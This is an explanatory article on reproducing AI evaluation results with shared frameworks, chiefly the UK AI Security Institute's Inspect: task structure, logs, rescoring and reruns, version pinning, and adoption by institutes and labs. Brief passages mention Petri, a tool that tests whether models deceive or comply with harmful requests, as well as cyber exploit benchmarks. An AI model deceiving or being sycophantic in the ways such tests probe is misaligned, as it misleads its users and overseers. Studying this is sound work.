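# Shared open-source evaluation frameworks and the reproducibility of AI test results

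## What does it mean to reproduce an AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation is a set of test items for an AI model, together with the rules for running the items and scoring the answers. Developers publish evaluation results when they release a model, and customers, researchers and governments use the results to compare models and judge how dangerous they might be. Outsiders often want to check these results, and they need software as well as access to the model to do so. In May 2024, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) released Inspect, a free, open-source library for building and running evaluations. Other government institutes and independent testers have since adopted it, so there is now some hope that an outsider could check a developer's score without rebuilding the whole test.

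### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a developer reports that its new model scores 83% on a test of 200 multiple-choice science questions, and a government institute wants to check that score.

Each question is a test item. The developer's code puts it inside a prompt, perhaps with some worked examples and an instruction to answer with a single letter. The code then sends the prompt to the model, cuts off the reply at some maximum length, searches the reply for a letter and checks that letter against the answer key. After doing this for all 200 questions, it computes an average. The harness is all the code and settings used to produce the model's score.

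One of those settings is the temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the software then draws one at random using those probabilities. At a temperature near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely fragment, while a higher temperature makes it pick the others more often.

Some tests require more than a multiple-choice answer. If the model has to repair a computer program, for example, the harness will include a scaffold, the code that lets a model act as an agent by calling it in a loop and giving it tools and a memory. The developer has probably also tried more than one prompt or scaffold. Elicitation means adjusting the prompts, tools, scaffold and computing budget so that the model shows what it can do. Differences in elicitation are one reason two competent teams can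 get different scores for the same model.

Inspect writes a log, the stored record of a run, for every test. The log holds each item's input, output, target answer and score, along with the name of the model and the settings, according to *Log Files*, a page of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for the software.

Few teams want to write all of this from scratch for every new test, so they use a framework, a reusable library that handles common tasks such as querying the model, dealing with errors and keeping logs. This definition follows the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guide, a joint work of government bodies from the UK, the US, Japan and elsewhere. People often confuse frameworks with harnesses, partly because one of the oldest frameworks has "harness" in its name. The developer and the institute could install the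 same framework and still run different harnesses, because each chose its own prompts and limits.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of eight cybersecurity tests, write the whole arrangement as a nest of functions:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula reads from the inside out. D is the set of test items, P turns them into prompts, and I obtains replies from the model m. E extracts an answer from each reply and scores it, and A combines the item scores into the final figure, S. The developer's 83% is the output of this whole chain, so the same model can get a different score if P or E changes.

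### Four ways to check the number

The word "reproduce" gives the institute little guidance about what to do next. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and reserves "replicability" for studies that address the same question with their own data. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, surveyed existing definitions and found that scientists don't agree on one. Under his own definition, independent investigators reproduce an experiment if they follow the original team's documentation and reach the same conclusion. By that standard, the institute could get 80% and still have reproduced the result, as long as the score supports the conclusion the developer drew from 83% (for instance, that the new model beats the old one).

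For an AI evaluation, it is more practical to ask which parts of the chain the institute repeats. This gives four checks.

*Rescoring* is the form of reproduction that takes the least computing. It applies the scoring rule again to the developer's stored outputs without calling the model, so only E and A run a second time. Since the outputs stay fixed, any change in the score must come from the scoring. Berriche and colleagues therefore use rescoring to isolate faults at the end of the chain.

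Rescoring is good at catching arithmetic errors. Suppose the model gets 135 of the 150 biology questions right and 31 of the 50 physics questions. Counting every question equally gives 166 out of 200, or 83%. Averaging the two subject scores, 90% and 62%, gives 76%. Real tests have the same ambiguity. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports that the choice of method moves scores by several percentage points on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, and that publications often leave out which method was used.

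To rescore, the institute needs the log, the answer key and the scoring rule, but not the model being tested. This usually takes little compute. The exception, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* instructions for Inspect show, is when the scoring rule has a second AI model grade the answers, because the institute then has to call that grader again.

Rescoring can't fix bad outputs. In one of the tests that Berriche and colleagues audited, the code stopped the model's reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break in its preliminary reasoning, before any answer, so its outputs came back empty. Rescoring those outputs would have produced the same dismal result. When the researchers let the model finish and removed the reasoning before looking for the answer, the score rose by 85.9 percentage points.

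*Rerunning* an evaluation means executing the same code again on the same model and collecting fresh outputs. This can reveal that the 83% was misreported, perhaps because it came from a different version of the model or was the best of five attempts. The institute now needs the model as well as the developer's code and settings, and it may not be able to get the model. Biderman and colleagues recall that when Meta's researchers reported on the first Llama model, they had to copy the scores of two rival models, PaLM and Chinchilla, from their developers' reports because neither model was public. Even access to a public model may not be enough. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different companies may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

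A rerun will rarely produce exactly the same answers as the original. At any temperature above zero, some of the 200 replies will change, so the institute might get 81% or 85% even if no one made a mistake.

Gundersen writes that the purest form of this check, running the same program on the same hardware, means "only that someone else pushes a button" and has little if any value. That seems too harsh when applied to AI developers. Biderman and colleagues describe published evaluations as advertisements, so there is some value in learning that a person with no stake in the result gets the same number.

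The institute could instead *reimplement* the evaluation, which means writing new code from the evaluation's description and running that. This requires the model, the test items and the description, but none of the developer's software. The institute is likely to find out how much the description left open. Biderman and colleagues compare a test's history to a game of telephone, because details get lost as each new group adapts the test to its own code. Even a small detail can cause errors. ARC, a set of school science questions, offers four possible answers to nearly every question, but one question has five, and a programmer who has read only a summary of the test could easily write code that mishandles it. They say publishing the prompts helps, though even the full prompts don't specify everything.

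A mismatch after reimplementing an evaluation is hard to interpret. The description may be ambiguous, the institute's new code may have a bug, or the developer's number may be wrong, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which. A match is stronger evidence for the result than a matching rerun, because two programs that different people wrote separately are less likely to contain the same mistake.

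The last possibility is to *corroborate* the result by seeing whether another test leads to the same conclusion. The institute might write 200 new science questions and see whether the model still does well. Everything in the chain may change except the model. Of the four checks, only this one can reveal a weak test, such as one whose questions had leaked into the model's training data, so that the 83% measured memory more than knowledge of science. Gundersen doesn't count this as reproduction, since it involves a new experiment, but he also argues that repeating an old experiment only makes people surer of what it found, and that only new experiments add evidence for the underlying claim.

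Corroboration requires the developer to supply only the model. Its weakness is that two tests of the same ability may give different results for reasons unrelated to that ability. Berriche and colleagues took two pairs of very similar tasks from different cybersecurity tests and compared how the tasks in each pair ranked the same ten models. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the pairs scored only 0.29 and 0.24. Most of the disagreement came from scoring conventions, such as whether a partly correct answer earns partial credit. So if the model scored 60% on the institute's new questions, the institute would need to check for such differences before accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

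### Why evaluators wanted common tools

For a long time, an institute that wanted to simply rerun another organisation's test often couldn't. Each organisation built its evaluation code around its own systems, so others had to reimplement a test to use it, which made any mismatch in results harder to interpret. *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire's post from later in 2024 about a public collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, describes implementations "siloed inside many separate organisations", with duplicated work and a lack of peer review.

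The best-known example of an evaluation result that failed to reproduce involves Meta's LLaMA 65B. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published MMLU scores for the model, 63.7 and 48.8. The test was nominally the same, but the scores differed because they came from different evaluation harnesses.

Developers have tended not to rerun competing models under a single setup. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that the developers had done so in only 8. Most comparisons in such reports therefore use scores that may have come from different setups.

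Researchers had built shared tools before the British government did. EleutherAI's *A framework for few-shot language model evaluation* (2021), usually known as the Language Model Evaluation Harness, let people run many tests on many models from one code base. Stanford's HELM followed in 2022. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models under standardized conditions. The average model had previously been tested on 17.9% of HELM's core tests, and the paper raised that to 96.0%. It also published all the prompts and replies, so that others could analyse the outputs without paying for new ones.

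The UK AI Safety Institute released Inspect on 10 May 2024. *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) presented it as a library for start-ups, academics, AI developers and governments that would allow "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, spoke of "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations" and hoped that Inspect would become a building block for other institutes. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published the same month, he gave a more political reason, which was that AI needs coordination across borders and institutions and that open-source software is one way to get it. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, has since described his aim as a technical foundation on which "governments, researchers,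 and labs" could work together.

For the institute checking the 83% score, the labs' choice of tools matters most. If the developer ran its test in Inspect and published the code, the institute can install the same version and start from the same code. If the developer used private code, the institute has to reimplement the test, however good its own tools are. Shared tools also have not yet led to consistent practice. Early in 2026, the US standards agency NIST judged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". Batzner and colleagues, who collect evaluation results from many sources, counted 31 reporting formats and report that different frameworks still give divergent scores for what is supposedly the same evaluation.

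Which of the four checks (rescoring, rerunning, reimplementing and corroborating) does a shared framework make easier, and which does it leave just as hard?

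## How does Inspect let someone else run an evaluation?

An outsider with the framework, the evaluation's code, and access to a model can run an Inspect evaluation with one command. This makes rescoring and rerunning much easier than they used to be. Inspect helps less with external dependencies, such as the company that serves the model or the website that hosts the questions.

### A question-and-answer task

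In Inspect, an evaluation is a *task* with three parts. The dataset holds the test items, each with an input (the question) and a target (the right answer, or guidance for grading). The solver is the code that gets an answer from the model. The scorer compares that answer with the target.

The code below is a slightly rearranged version of an example in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation. It tests a model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The text after each # is a comment for human readers.

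```python
from inspect_ai import Task, task
from inspect_ai.solver import generate
from inspect_ai.scorer import model_graded_qa
from inspect_ai.dataset import hf_dataset, FieldSpec

@task                              # lets the user run the test by name
def simpleqa():
    questions = hf_dataset(        # download the test items
        "codelion/SimpleQA-Verified",
        split="train",
        # which columns hold the question and the answer
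        sample_fields=FieldSpec(input="problem", target="answer"),
    )
    return Task(
        dataset=questions,
        solver=generate(),         # send each question to the model once
        scorer=model_graded_qa(),  # have a model grade each reply
    )
```

One command runs it:

```bash
inspect eval simpleqa.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna
```

Inspect downloads the questions from Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, and sends each one to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The replies are free text, so the scorer can't look for a matching letter. Instead, it sends each reply and the target answer to a grader model, which grades the reply. Inspect then displays the overall score and writes the log.

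The outsider can test a different model by changing the name after `--model`. Inspect has built-in support for more than 20 providers (companies and services that run models for others) and can also run downloaded models on the user's own hardware.

As the last line of the task is written, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user chooses a grader. Changing the model therefore changes the grader too, so a higher score may mean that the new model answers questions better or just that it is more lenient about its own mistakes. Adding `--model-role grader=google/gemini-2.5-pro` to the command keeps the grader the same for every model.

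The user can also ask each question more than once. In Inspect, an epoch is one pass over the test items, and the default is a single epoch. With `--epochs 5`, the model answers every question five times and Inspect combines the five scores by a rule called a reducer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Options* page lists the mean, median, mode and maximum among the built-in reducers. For example, a model that gets a question right in two epochs out of five earns 0.4 under the mean, 0 under the mode and 1 under the maximum. How many epochs a comparison needs depends on how small a difference the user wants to detect.

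### What changes when the task is agentic

Some tests require the model to act. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a type of cybersecurity exercise, the model has to search a computer for a hidden piece of text called the flag. Much of the task looks the same in code, but the solver is now an agent:

```python
return Task(
    dataset=read_dataset(),        # the challenges, with files for each
    solver=react(                  # the scaffold: a loop around the model
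        prompt=AGENT_PROMPT,
        tools=[bash(), python()],  # shell commands and Python code
        attempts=3,                # up to three submissions
    ),
    scorer=includes(),             # is the flag in the final answer?
    sandbox="docker",              # where the commands run
    message_limit=30,              # stop after 30 messages
)
```

For each challenge, Inspect copies the files into a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's commands run. The `react()` scaffold prompts the model for its next step, runs the tool the model calls, returns the output to the model and repeats until the model submits an answer. The scorer only checks whether the answer contains the flag, so this task doesn't need a grader model.

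An outsider rerunning an agentic task has more settings to match. A model that needs 35 messages to find a flag will fail under a limit of 30, and a model allowed three submissions has an advantage over one allowed a single submission. Besides messages, Inspect can limit tokens (the short fragments of text that models read and write), running time and cost. Message and token limits carry over well between organisations, but a limit on running time doesn't, because an agent on a slow provider gets less done in an hour. Inspect therefore offers a separate limit on working time, which excludes periods such as waiting for an overloaded provider. The UK AI Security Institute advises users to set an ordinary time limit as well, because the working time measure can undercount.

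Users can replace `react()` with an outside product such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. Anyone rerunning the evaluation then also needs to match the version of that product.

### What the log stores

The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log* reference documents every field of the log. These are the main ones at the top level:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `status` | Whether the run is a success, an error, a cancellation or still unfinished |
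| `eval` | The identity of the task and model, with all the settings |
| `plan` | The solvers, in order, with their parameters |
| `results` | The overall scores, with counts of planned and completed items |
| `stats` | Start and finish times and the number of tokens each model used |
| `error` | The error message, if an error halted the run |
| `samples` | The full record of each test item |
| `reductions` | Each item's score after combining epochs |
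| `config_updates` | Changes to the settings during the run |
| `log_updates` | Changes to the log's tags and metadata after the run |

Someone rerunning the test will mostly need `eval`. It contains the task's name, version, source file and arguments, including any left at their defaults. It also lists the solver, the model, the grader and any other models with a role in the test, along with generation settings such as temperature. Finally, it records the number of epochs, the limits, the sandbox type and the software package versions.

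The `eval` field also identifies the exact code if the developer kept it in Git, which tracks changes to software. The log stores the address of the code repository, the identifier of the commit (a saved state of the code) and a flag called `dirty`. If `dirty` is true, the developer's folder contained changes or files that weren't part of the commit, so the code that produced the score may exist only on the developer's computer.

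The `samples` field has an entry for each item in each epoch. Each entry contains the input, target, output, scores, the whole conversation, any errors and any limit that stopped the model. It also lists events in order, including calls to the model and to tools. For a capture-the-flag challenge, a reader can see every command the agent ran and what it returned.

Some less prominent fields in the log can change how a reader interprets a score. Anthropic's interface, for example, lets users name a fallback model to answer when safety classifiers refuse a request. The log lists each fallback, so a reader can tell whether the score partly reflects a second model's answers. The log also counts unscored items, which Inspect leaves out of the average. Suppose a model gets 166 of 200 questions right, or 83%. If the scorer had failed to grade ten of the 34 wrong answers, the model's score would have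 been 166 out of 190, or 87.4%.

The log also has gaps. By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for failed calls, though the `--log-model-api` option keeps them all. The dataset entry lists the dataset's name, location, number of items and item identifiers, but has no field for its revision. The sandbox entry lists a type and a configuration file, but has no separate field for a fingerprint of the software inside. An outsider can still detect changed questions by comparing their text with the log, but changes to the sandbox software are much harder to notice.

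### Working from someone else's log

An outsider can open the log in Inspect View, a browser-based viewer, or turn it into tables. The functions in the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Dataframes* guide can produce one row per run, item, message or event. Tools from other organisations can also read the format. For example, Transluce's *Inspect* guide explains how to import logs into Docent, its software for examining what agents did.

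Rescoring takes one command:

```bash
inspect score developer_log.eval --scorer my_scorer.py
```

Inspect applies the new scorer to the stored outputs. By default it writes a new file and puts the new scores beside the old ones, so it is easy to see which items the two scoring rules score differently. The outsider can also keep the scoring rule and change the grader. In an example from the UK AI Security Institute, four graders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral score the same log. The choice of grader would hardly matter if all four gave scores within a point of each other, but if the scores ranged from 70% to 90%, a published 83% would depend heavily on which grader the developer chose.

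People sometimes correct individual scores by hand, such as after finding a bug in the grader. Inspect's editing function preserves the original value and can record who made the change and why. This helps honest colleagues keep track of their work, but it can't prove that a log is genuine. The UK AI Security Institute writes, "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it." An outsider who doubts the log itself has to collect new outputs.

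The command `inspect eval-retry` resumes a crashed or interrupted run and reuses the items the model had already completed, so it isn't meant for repeating someone else's evaluation. If a developer's run stopped after 150 of 200 questions, a retry would combine 150 answers from the developer's run with 50 new ones.

For a full rerun, the outsider extracts the settings from the log and runs the task again with them:

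```bash
inspect log export-config developer_log.eval > run.yaml
inspect eval --run-config run.yaml
```

The file `run.yaml` specifies the task, the model and any other models with a role, the generation settings, the solver and the run settings. Command-line options override the file, so adding `--model anthropic/claude-sonnet-4-6` to the second command runs the same test on another model. The file refers to the task's code but doesn't contain it, so the outsider has to get the code from the developer. The outsider should also install the package versions listed in the log before starting.

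Rescoring and retrying pose a security risk because they can run code and use settings specified in the log, so the institute tells users to do so only with logs they trust. An outsider checking a developer's claims may not trust the developer's logs, and would be safer using an isolated machine.

### Changing one part at a time

Suppose a developer reports that its new model solves 60% of a set of capture-the-flag challenges, while a rival's model has a published score of 45% on the same challenges. The two companies used different scaffolds, so the gap could come from the models or the scaffolds. If both the task and the developer's solver are available in Inspect, an outsider can run the rival's model with the developer's solver. If the rival's model then scores 58%, most of the 15-point gap came from the scaffold and other settings.

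Inspect keeps the task, the solver and the model separate, so an outsider can hold two of them fixed and change the third. Changing the model gives a fair comparison between models. Changing the solver shows how much the score depends on elicitation. Running the same model and solver on another task can corroborate the original finding. Meridian Labs, which develops Inspect with the institute, also makes *Inspect Flow*, a tool that automates such comparisons. One of its examples runs every combination of two tasks, two models and four levels of reasoning effort, for 16 evaluations.

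According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Task Configuration* guide, the user can change the model, solver, grader, sandbox and most limits from the command line, but needs a few lines of Python to change the dataset, or to change the scorer during a live run. A new solver replaces the old one completely, but any setup steps the task's author defined separately still run first.

The same flexibility lets users change a setting by accident. Inspect automatically reads a `.env` file in the current folder or, if there isn't one, in a folder above it, and settings in that file override the task author's. If a user set the temperature to zero in that file and forgot about it, every later task would run at zero, even if its author had chosen another temperature. The log would show the temperature, but the user might not think to check it.

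### What the user has to pin

To pin a piece of software is to insist on one exact version of it. The first thing to pin is Inspect itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists 24 releases between 16 September and 31 October 2026, and several of them could change a model's score:

- Before version 0.3.264, Inspect's multiple-choice code marked a correct answer wrong if the model had put the letter in bold.
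- Version 0.3.270 changed how `f1()`, a scorer that measures the overlap in words between an answer and the target, handles repeated words. Scores can rise or fall as a result.
- Version 0.3.277 fixed a bug that could give a perfect score when the target was effectively empty.
- Version 0.3.278 corrected the order of text and images in some prompts, with a warning that "baselines may shift on rerun".

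Pinning the framework is simple, because the log lists the version and `pip install inspect-ai==0.3.263` installs exactly that one. Meridian Labs also recommends fixing the Python version, using commit identifiers for any code from Git, and keeping a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package the software depends on. The example configuration in *Running Evaluations*, a guide from the evaluation organisation METR, ties a collection of tests to a single commit.

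However, an old version keeps its old bugs. A rerun with version 0.3.263 would reproduce the developer's number partly by repeating the mistake about bold letters. Old versions can also stop working when a provider changes its interface. Requests to Perplexity's models failed after the company moved them to a new interface, until version 0.3.283 of Inspect fixed the problem. It makes sense to run the pinned version first to check whether it reproduces the published number, and then rescore the outputs with the current version to see how much the later scorer fixes change the result.

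The evaluation's own code changes too. Inspect Evals, the shared collection of ready-made tests, gives each test a version such as 3-A. Its *Task Versioning* policy raises the number after any change that could make new scores incomparable with old ones, and the letter when the way of calling the test changes. The log stores the number. Without it, the *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* guide points out, people could mistake a change in the test for an improvement in the model. The *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* guide treats two logs with the same task version as comparable. That seems too generous if the logs come from different versions of Inspect, given how much the framework's own scorers have changed.

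The name of a test can be ambiguous. The catalogue on the UK AI Security Institute's *Evals* page has two entries for Frontier-CS, a set of open-ended computer science problems. One has 238 items, and the other has 172 because it leaves out the research problems. Anyone who reports a score should give the full task name, such as `inspect_evals/frontier_cs`.

The dataset version has to be fixed separately. The SimpleQA code above doesn't specify a revision, so it loads whatever version Hugging Face currently provides. According to a copy of Inspect's release notes at Safety CLI, Inspect added a `revision` option that accepts a branch name or a commit identifier. A commit is safer because a branch can be updated with newer data. Neither helps if the dataset is taken offline. Inspect Evals still lists MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, but notes that the dataset is no longer online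 after a copyright complaint from The Art of Problem Solving. Only people who had saved a copy can now rerun that test on the original questions.

For agentic tasks, the sandbox can change as well. A Docker sandbox starts from an image, a package containing an operating system and other software. Task authors usually refer to an image by a name and a label, but its publisher can later put different software under the same label. Task authors can avoid this by using the image's digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents. They can also share the finished image so that outsiders don't have to build their own. With the `--sandbox-prebuilt` option, Inspect skips the build and stops if the image is missing.

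No such fix exists for tests that use the live internet. Inspect Evals includes tests that require an agent to browse the web, and a month later pages may have changed or vanished, or someone may have posted the answers. The original log records what the agent's tools returned at the time, which is enough to check how it reached its answer. An outsider could rerun the test on saved copies of the pages, but that would be a different test from one on the live web.

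Graders are only partly under the user's control. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* describes a grader as "part of the measurement instrument", so it deserves as much care as the scoring code. The user can name an exact grader, preferably with a date in its name, but can't stop the provider from retiring it. According to Inspect's release notes, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, retired the name `deepseek-v4-flash` and now answers requests for it with a newer model, V4.1 Flash. A rerun with the old name would use a different grader without raising an error. The tested model can change in the same way. A downloaded open-weight model avoids the problem because the user keeps the file.

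### Defaults that differ between providers

A run can have every version pinned and still treat models unequally, because any setting the user leaves blank takes a default value and the defaults vary. Uryu (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, used Inspect to test five models on what they knew about 21,955 species. Uryu set the temperature to zero for all five but left the maximum length of a reply at Inspect's defaults, which were as follows:

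| Model | Default maximum reply (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B | 4,096 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32,768 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64,000 |
| Grok 3 | 131,072 |

Grok 3 could write 32 times as much as the two open-weight models, which Uryu ran locally. This probably made little difference to the results, because the questions called for short answers and Uryu had excluded reasoning models. The same defaults could distort a test of reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. A model limited to 4,096 tokens might run out before it reached an answer, and a reader of the results would see only a low score. Since the two open-weight models had the lowest limit, the error would also make open-weight models look worse than commercial ones.

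Uryu reported the limits and the version of Inspect (0.3.116), so an outsider can set the same values. Most developers of a new test could avoid the issue by adding `--max-tokens` to the command, set to a value that every model supports and that leaves room for the longest answers.

Other settings are harder to equalise. The default reasoning effort varies by provider and model, and some models don't accept every level, so there may be no single value that works for all. The institute lists OpenAI, Google and a few other providers as supporting a random seed, a number that makes random choices repeatable, but the list doesn't include Anthropic. Even with a seed and a temperature of zero, a hosted model can give different answers to the same question because of how the provider's servers work.

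The log doesn't fully solve this either. It records the settings that the user or the task specified and the raw requests that Inspect sent. If a request leaves out the reasoning effort, the provider sets it on its own servers, and the outsider has to find out from the provider what the value was on the day of the run.

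## Who uses Inspect, and do AI developers use it for the results they publish?

Government institutes and independent evaluators have said publicly that they run tests in Inspect. It is harder to tell whether AI developers use it for the scores they publish. A company can contribute code to Inspect, or write a test that others run in it, and still produce its own scores with private software. Anthropic comes closest to using Inspect publicly, because its safety assessments include a tool that works with it.

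### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the most obvious user of Inspect. When it released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to its testing infrastructure, it wrote that Inspect "powers many of AISI's frontier evaluations". It also said that other government institutions had adopted Inspect, but didn't name them.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, names Inspect in its publications. On 1 May 2026, CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and reported that it had run the agentic tests with Inspect's built-in ReAct agent, the `react()` scaffold from the capture-the-flag example.

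CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese model, gives more detail. For FrontierScience, a set of science problems from OpenAI, CAISI used the ready-made Inspect version. It reimplemented ExploitBench, in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, and tuned the scaffold to match the official version closely. CAISI also reported the budgets, such as 300 messages per task on ExploitBench, so an outsider would have a starting point for rerunning that test.

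Even the institutes don't always say which framework they used. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published two weeks after the GLM-5.2 assessment, doesn't mention one. It gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's earlier figure was 21.4%. It doesn't explain the difference, so a reader can't tell whether it came from the code, the settings or chance. One of the two institutes created Inspect, so when a publication doesn't mention Inspect, that is only weak evidence that nobody used it.

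The Shanghai AI Laboratory measured the general abilities of 18 models before assessing their risks in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It used OpenCompass, an open-source Chinese framework, to test coding, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and knowledge. It chose Inspect for two agentic tests, GAIA and USACO, because Inspect supports tools, file access and work over many steps.

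The Shanghai researchers named the scaffold (ReAct again) and the limit of 75 messages, but contradicted themselves about the scoring. They wrote in one place that they scored the agentic tests by Pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, and in another that USACO used Pass@1, which allows only one attempt. An outsider with the same version of Inspect would still have to ask which rule produced the published scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report and dropped the chapter on general abilities, where the laboratory had described both frameworks.

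### Independent evaluators

On 13 November 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI agents for dangerous behaviour, announced that it would replace its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. It had already run tens of thousands of test items in its own framework. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains the choice in unusual detail.

Inspect appealed to Apollo mainly because it would make it easier to share work with other organisations. Apollo had found it "quite painful" to move its tests into its partners' frameworks, and it hoped that everyone would settle on Inspect. It also saw little sense in each organisation separately solving the same problems, such as how to build a secure sandbox. A common framework would make it easier for teams to compare code and discuss methods. Apollo also wanted to support open-source tools in general.

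By switching to Inspect, however, Apollo would lose control over basic design decisions. Its own framework prioritized type safety (catching certain programming errors before the code runs), and Inspect did not. Apollo's framework was also narrower, and therefore more efficient for its work. New features might take longer if someone else had to approve them, and moving the existing tests could take weeks and introduce new bugs.

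The trial changed Apollo's mind about some of these drawbacks. Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within hours, and they added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo concluded that the team would maintain the software "for at least a few years". Its decision therefore rested partly on confidence in a small group of people. That is a reasonable basis for choosing software, but it makes it important who employs and pays them.

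METR, which estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, built its own platform, Vivaria, in 2023. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates made with Inspect and a comparison of the two platforms that found mostly small differences. Vivaria's documentation now recommends Inspect for new projects. Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of METR's technical staff, has called Inspect "absolutely central to METR's evaluations".

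METR still needed its own software, *Hawk*, to run Inspect evaluations at scale on cloud computers. A researcher lists the tasks, agents and models in a file. Hawk then creates the isolated environments, manages the passwords for model providers and loads the results into a database.

### What is known about the developers

AI developers have contributed to Inspect since its first year. In 2024, UK AISI counted "frontier labs" among the groups behind the framework's more than 50 contributors, and the number of contributors has since passed 240. But a contribution alone doesn't show how much a company uses Inspect. An engineer might contribute a fix because the company runs all its tests in Inspect, or because one team tried it for a week.

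Several developers' tests are also available in Inspect. The examples in the UK AI Security Institute's documentation include OpenAI's SimpleQA and a capture-the-flag test whose full version in Inspect Evals carries Google DeepMind's initials. This helps outsiders run the tests. CAISI, for example, ran OpenAI's FrontierScience in Inspect and got a score of 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the availability of these tests doesn't show that OpenAI or Google DeepMind uses Inspect to compute its own scores.

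Anthropic has a stronger connection through Petri, an open-source tool for testing how models behave. UK AISI lists Petri among the frameworks that extend Inspect. One model, the auditor, simulates situations in which the tested model might deceive someone or cooperate with a harmful request. A second model, the judge, reads the transcripts and scores them for bad behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some of the findings it publishes about its own models come from a public tool. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) also reports results for more recent frontier models.

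Petri, however, measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy, not the capabilities that most model announcements focus on, and it supplies only part of the alignment assessment. To rerun a Petri test, an outsider would also need the same auditor, judge and starting scenarios, because a stronger auditor could provoke bad behaviour that a weaker one would miss.

Developers usually publish capability scores in a system card, the document that reports a new model's abilities and risks. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the cybersecurity results as coming from "our internal evaluation suite" and includes ExploitBench among the tests. This description indicates that Anthropic controls the suite but doesn't identify the framework, which could be Inspect.

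ExploitBench has at least two implementations, the original and CAISI's, so the test's name alone doesn't identify the framework used to run it. Unless a developer names the framework alongside its headline scores, it makes sense to treat the framework as unknown, whatever tools the company has released.

### Why a developer might keep an internal system

Apollo's worries about switching probably apply even more to a large developer. A company with hundreds of private tests has more code to move than Apollo did, and more specialised needs. The UK institute's Playbook has five layers. Inspect belongs to the first, Evaluate, and the other four cover isolating dangerous code, connecting to models, giving researchers a place to work and running very large models. A large developer already has infrastructure for these four tasks, which it needs to train and serve its models, and its existing tests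 are likely to depend on that infrastructure.

Training gives developers a reason, which Apollo didn't have, to keep tests in their own software. They may want to test a model repeatedly during training to see whether it is improving. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, the code that scores a test can also supply the reward. A developer that moved such a test to Inspect would have to connect Inspect to its training system or maintain two copies of the scoring code.

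Switching also makes new results hard to compare with old ones. When METR moved to Inspect and expanded its set of tasks, it produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some would have needed significant changes to the scaffold. A developer can keep its own old models, but it would still have to rerun them or accept charts that mix scores from two systems.

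Secrecy need not stop a developer from using Inspect. The package page for UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) lists an MIT licence, so a company can use and alter the software without publishing anything. Users can also write an extension that connects Inspect to a private model, so a developer could test an unreleased model without sending data to the institute. Secrecy does give a developer reason to withhold test items, prompts and logs, and without those an outsider gains little from knowing that the developer used Inspect.

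A developer could also keep its internal system and release an Inspect version of the test. It would then have to run both versions on the same model and publish both scores, because otherwise outsiders would be checking a program that did not produce the published score.

### Rival and complementary frameworks

Some other open frameworks are better suited than Inspect to particular jobs. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness is a common choice for running standard question sets on open-weight models. OpenCompass does similar work, from preparing the data to reporting the results, and has a public leaderboard. The Shanghai researchers saved computing time on their OpenCompass results by copying scores from that leaderboard where they could and running only the missing tests themselves.

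Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, combines standard tests with red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for ways to make a model misbehave. NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator packages other projects' harnesses in containers so users can run them through one interface. NeMo Evaluator can therefore complement the EleutherAI harness as well as compete with it.

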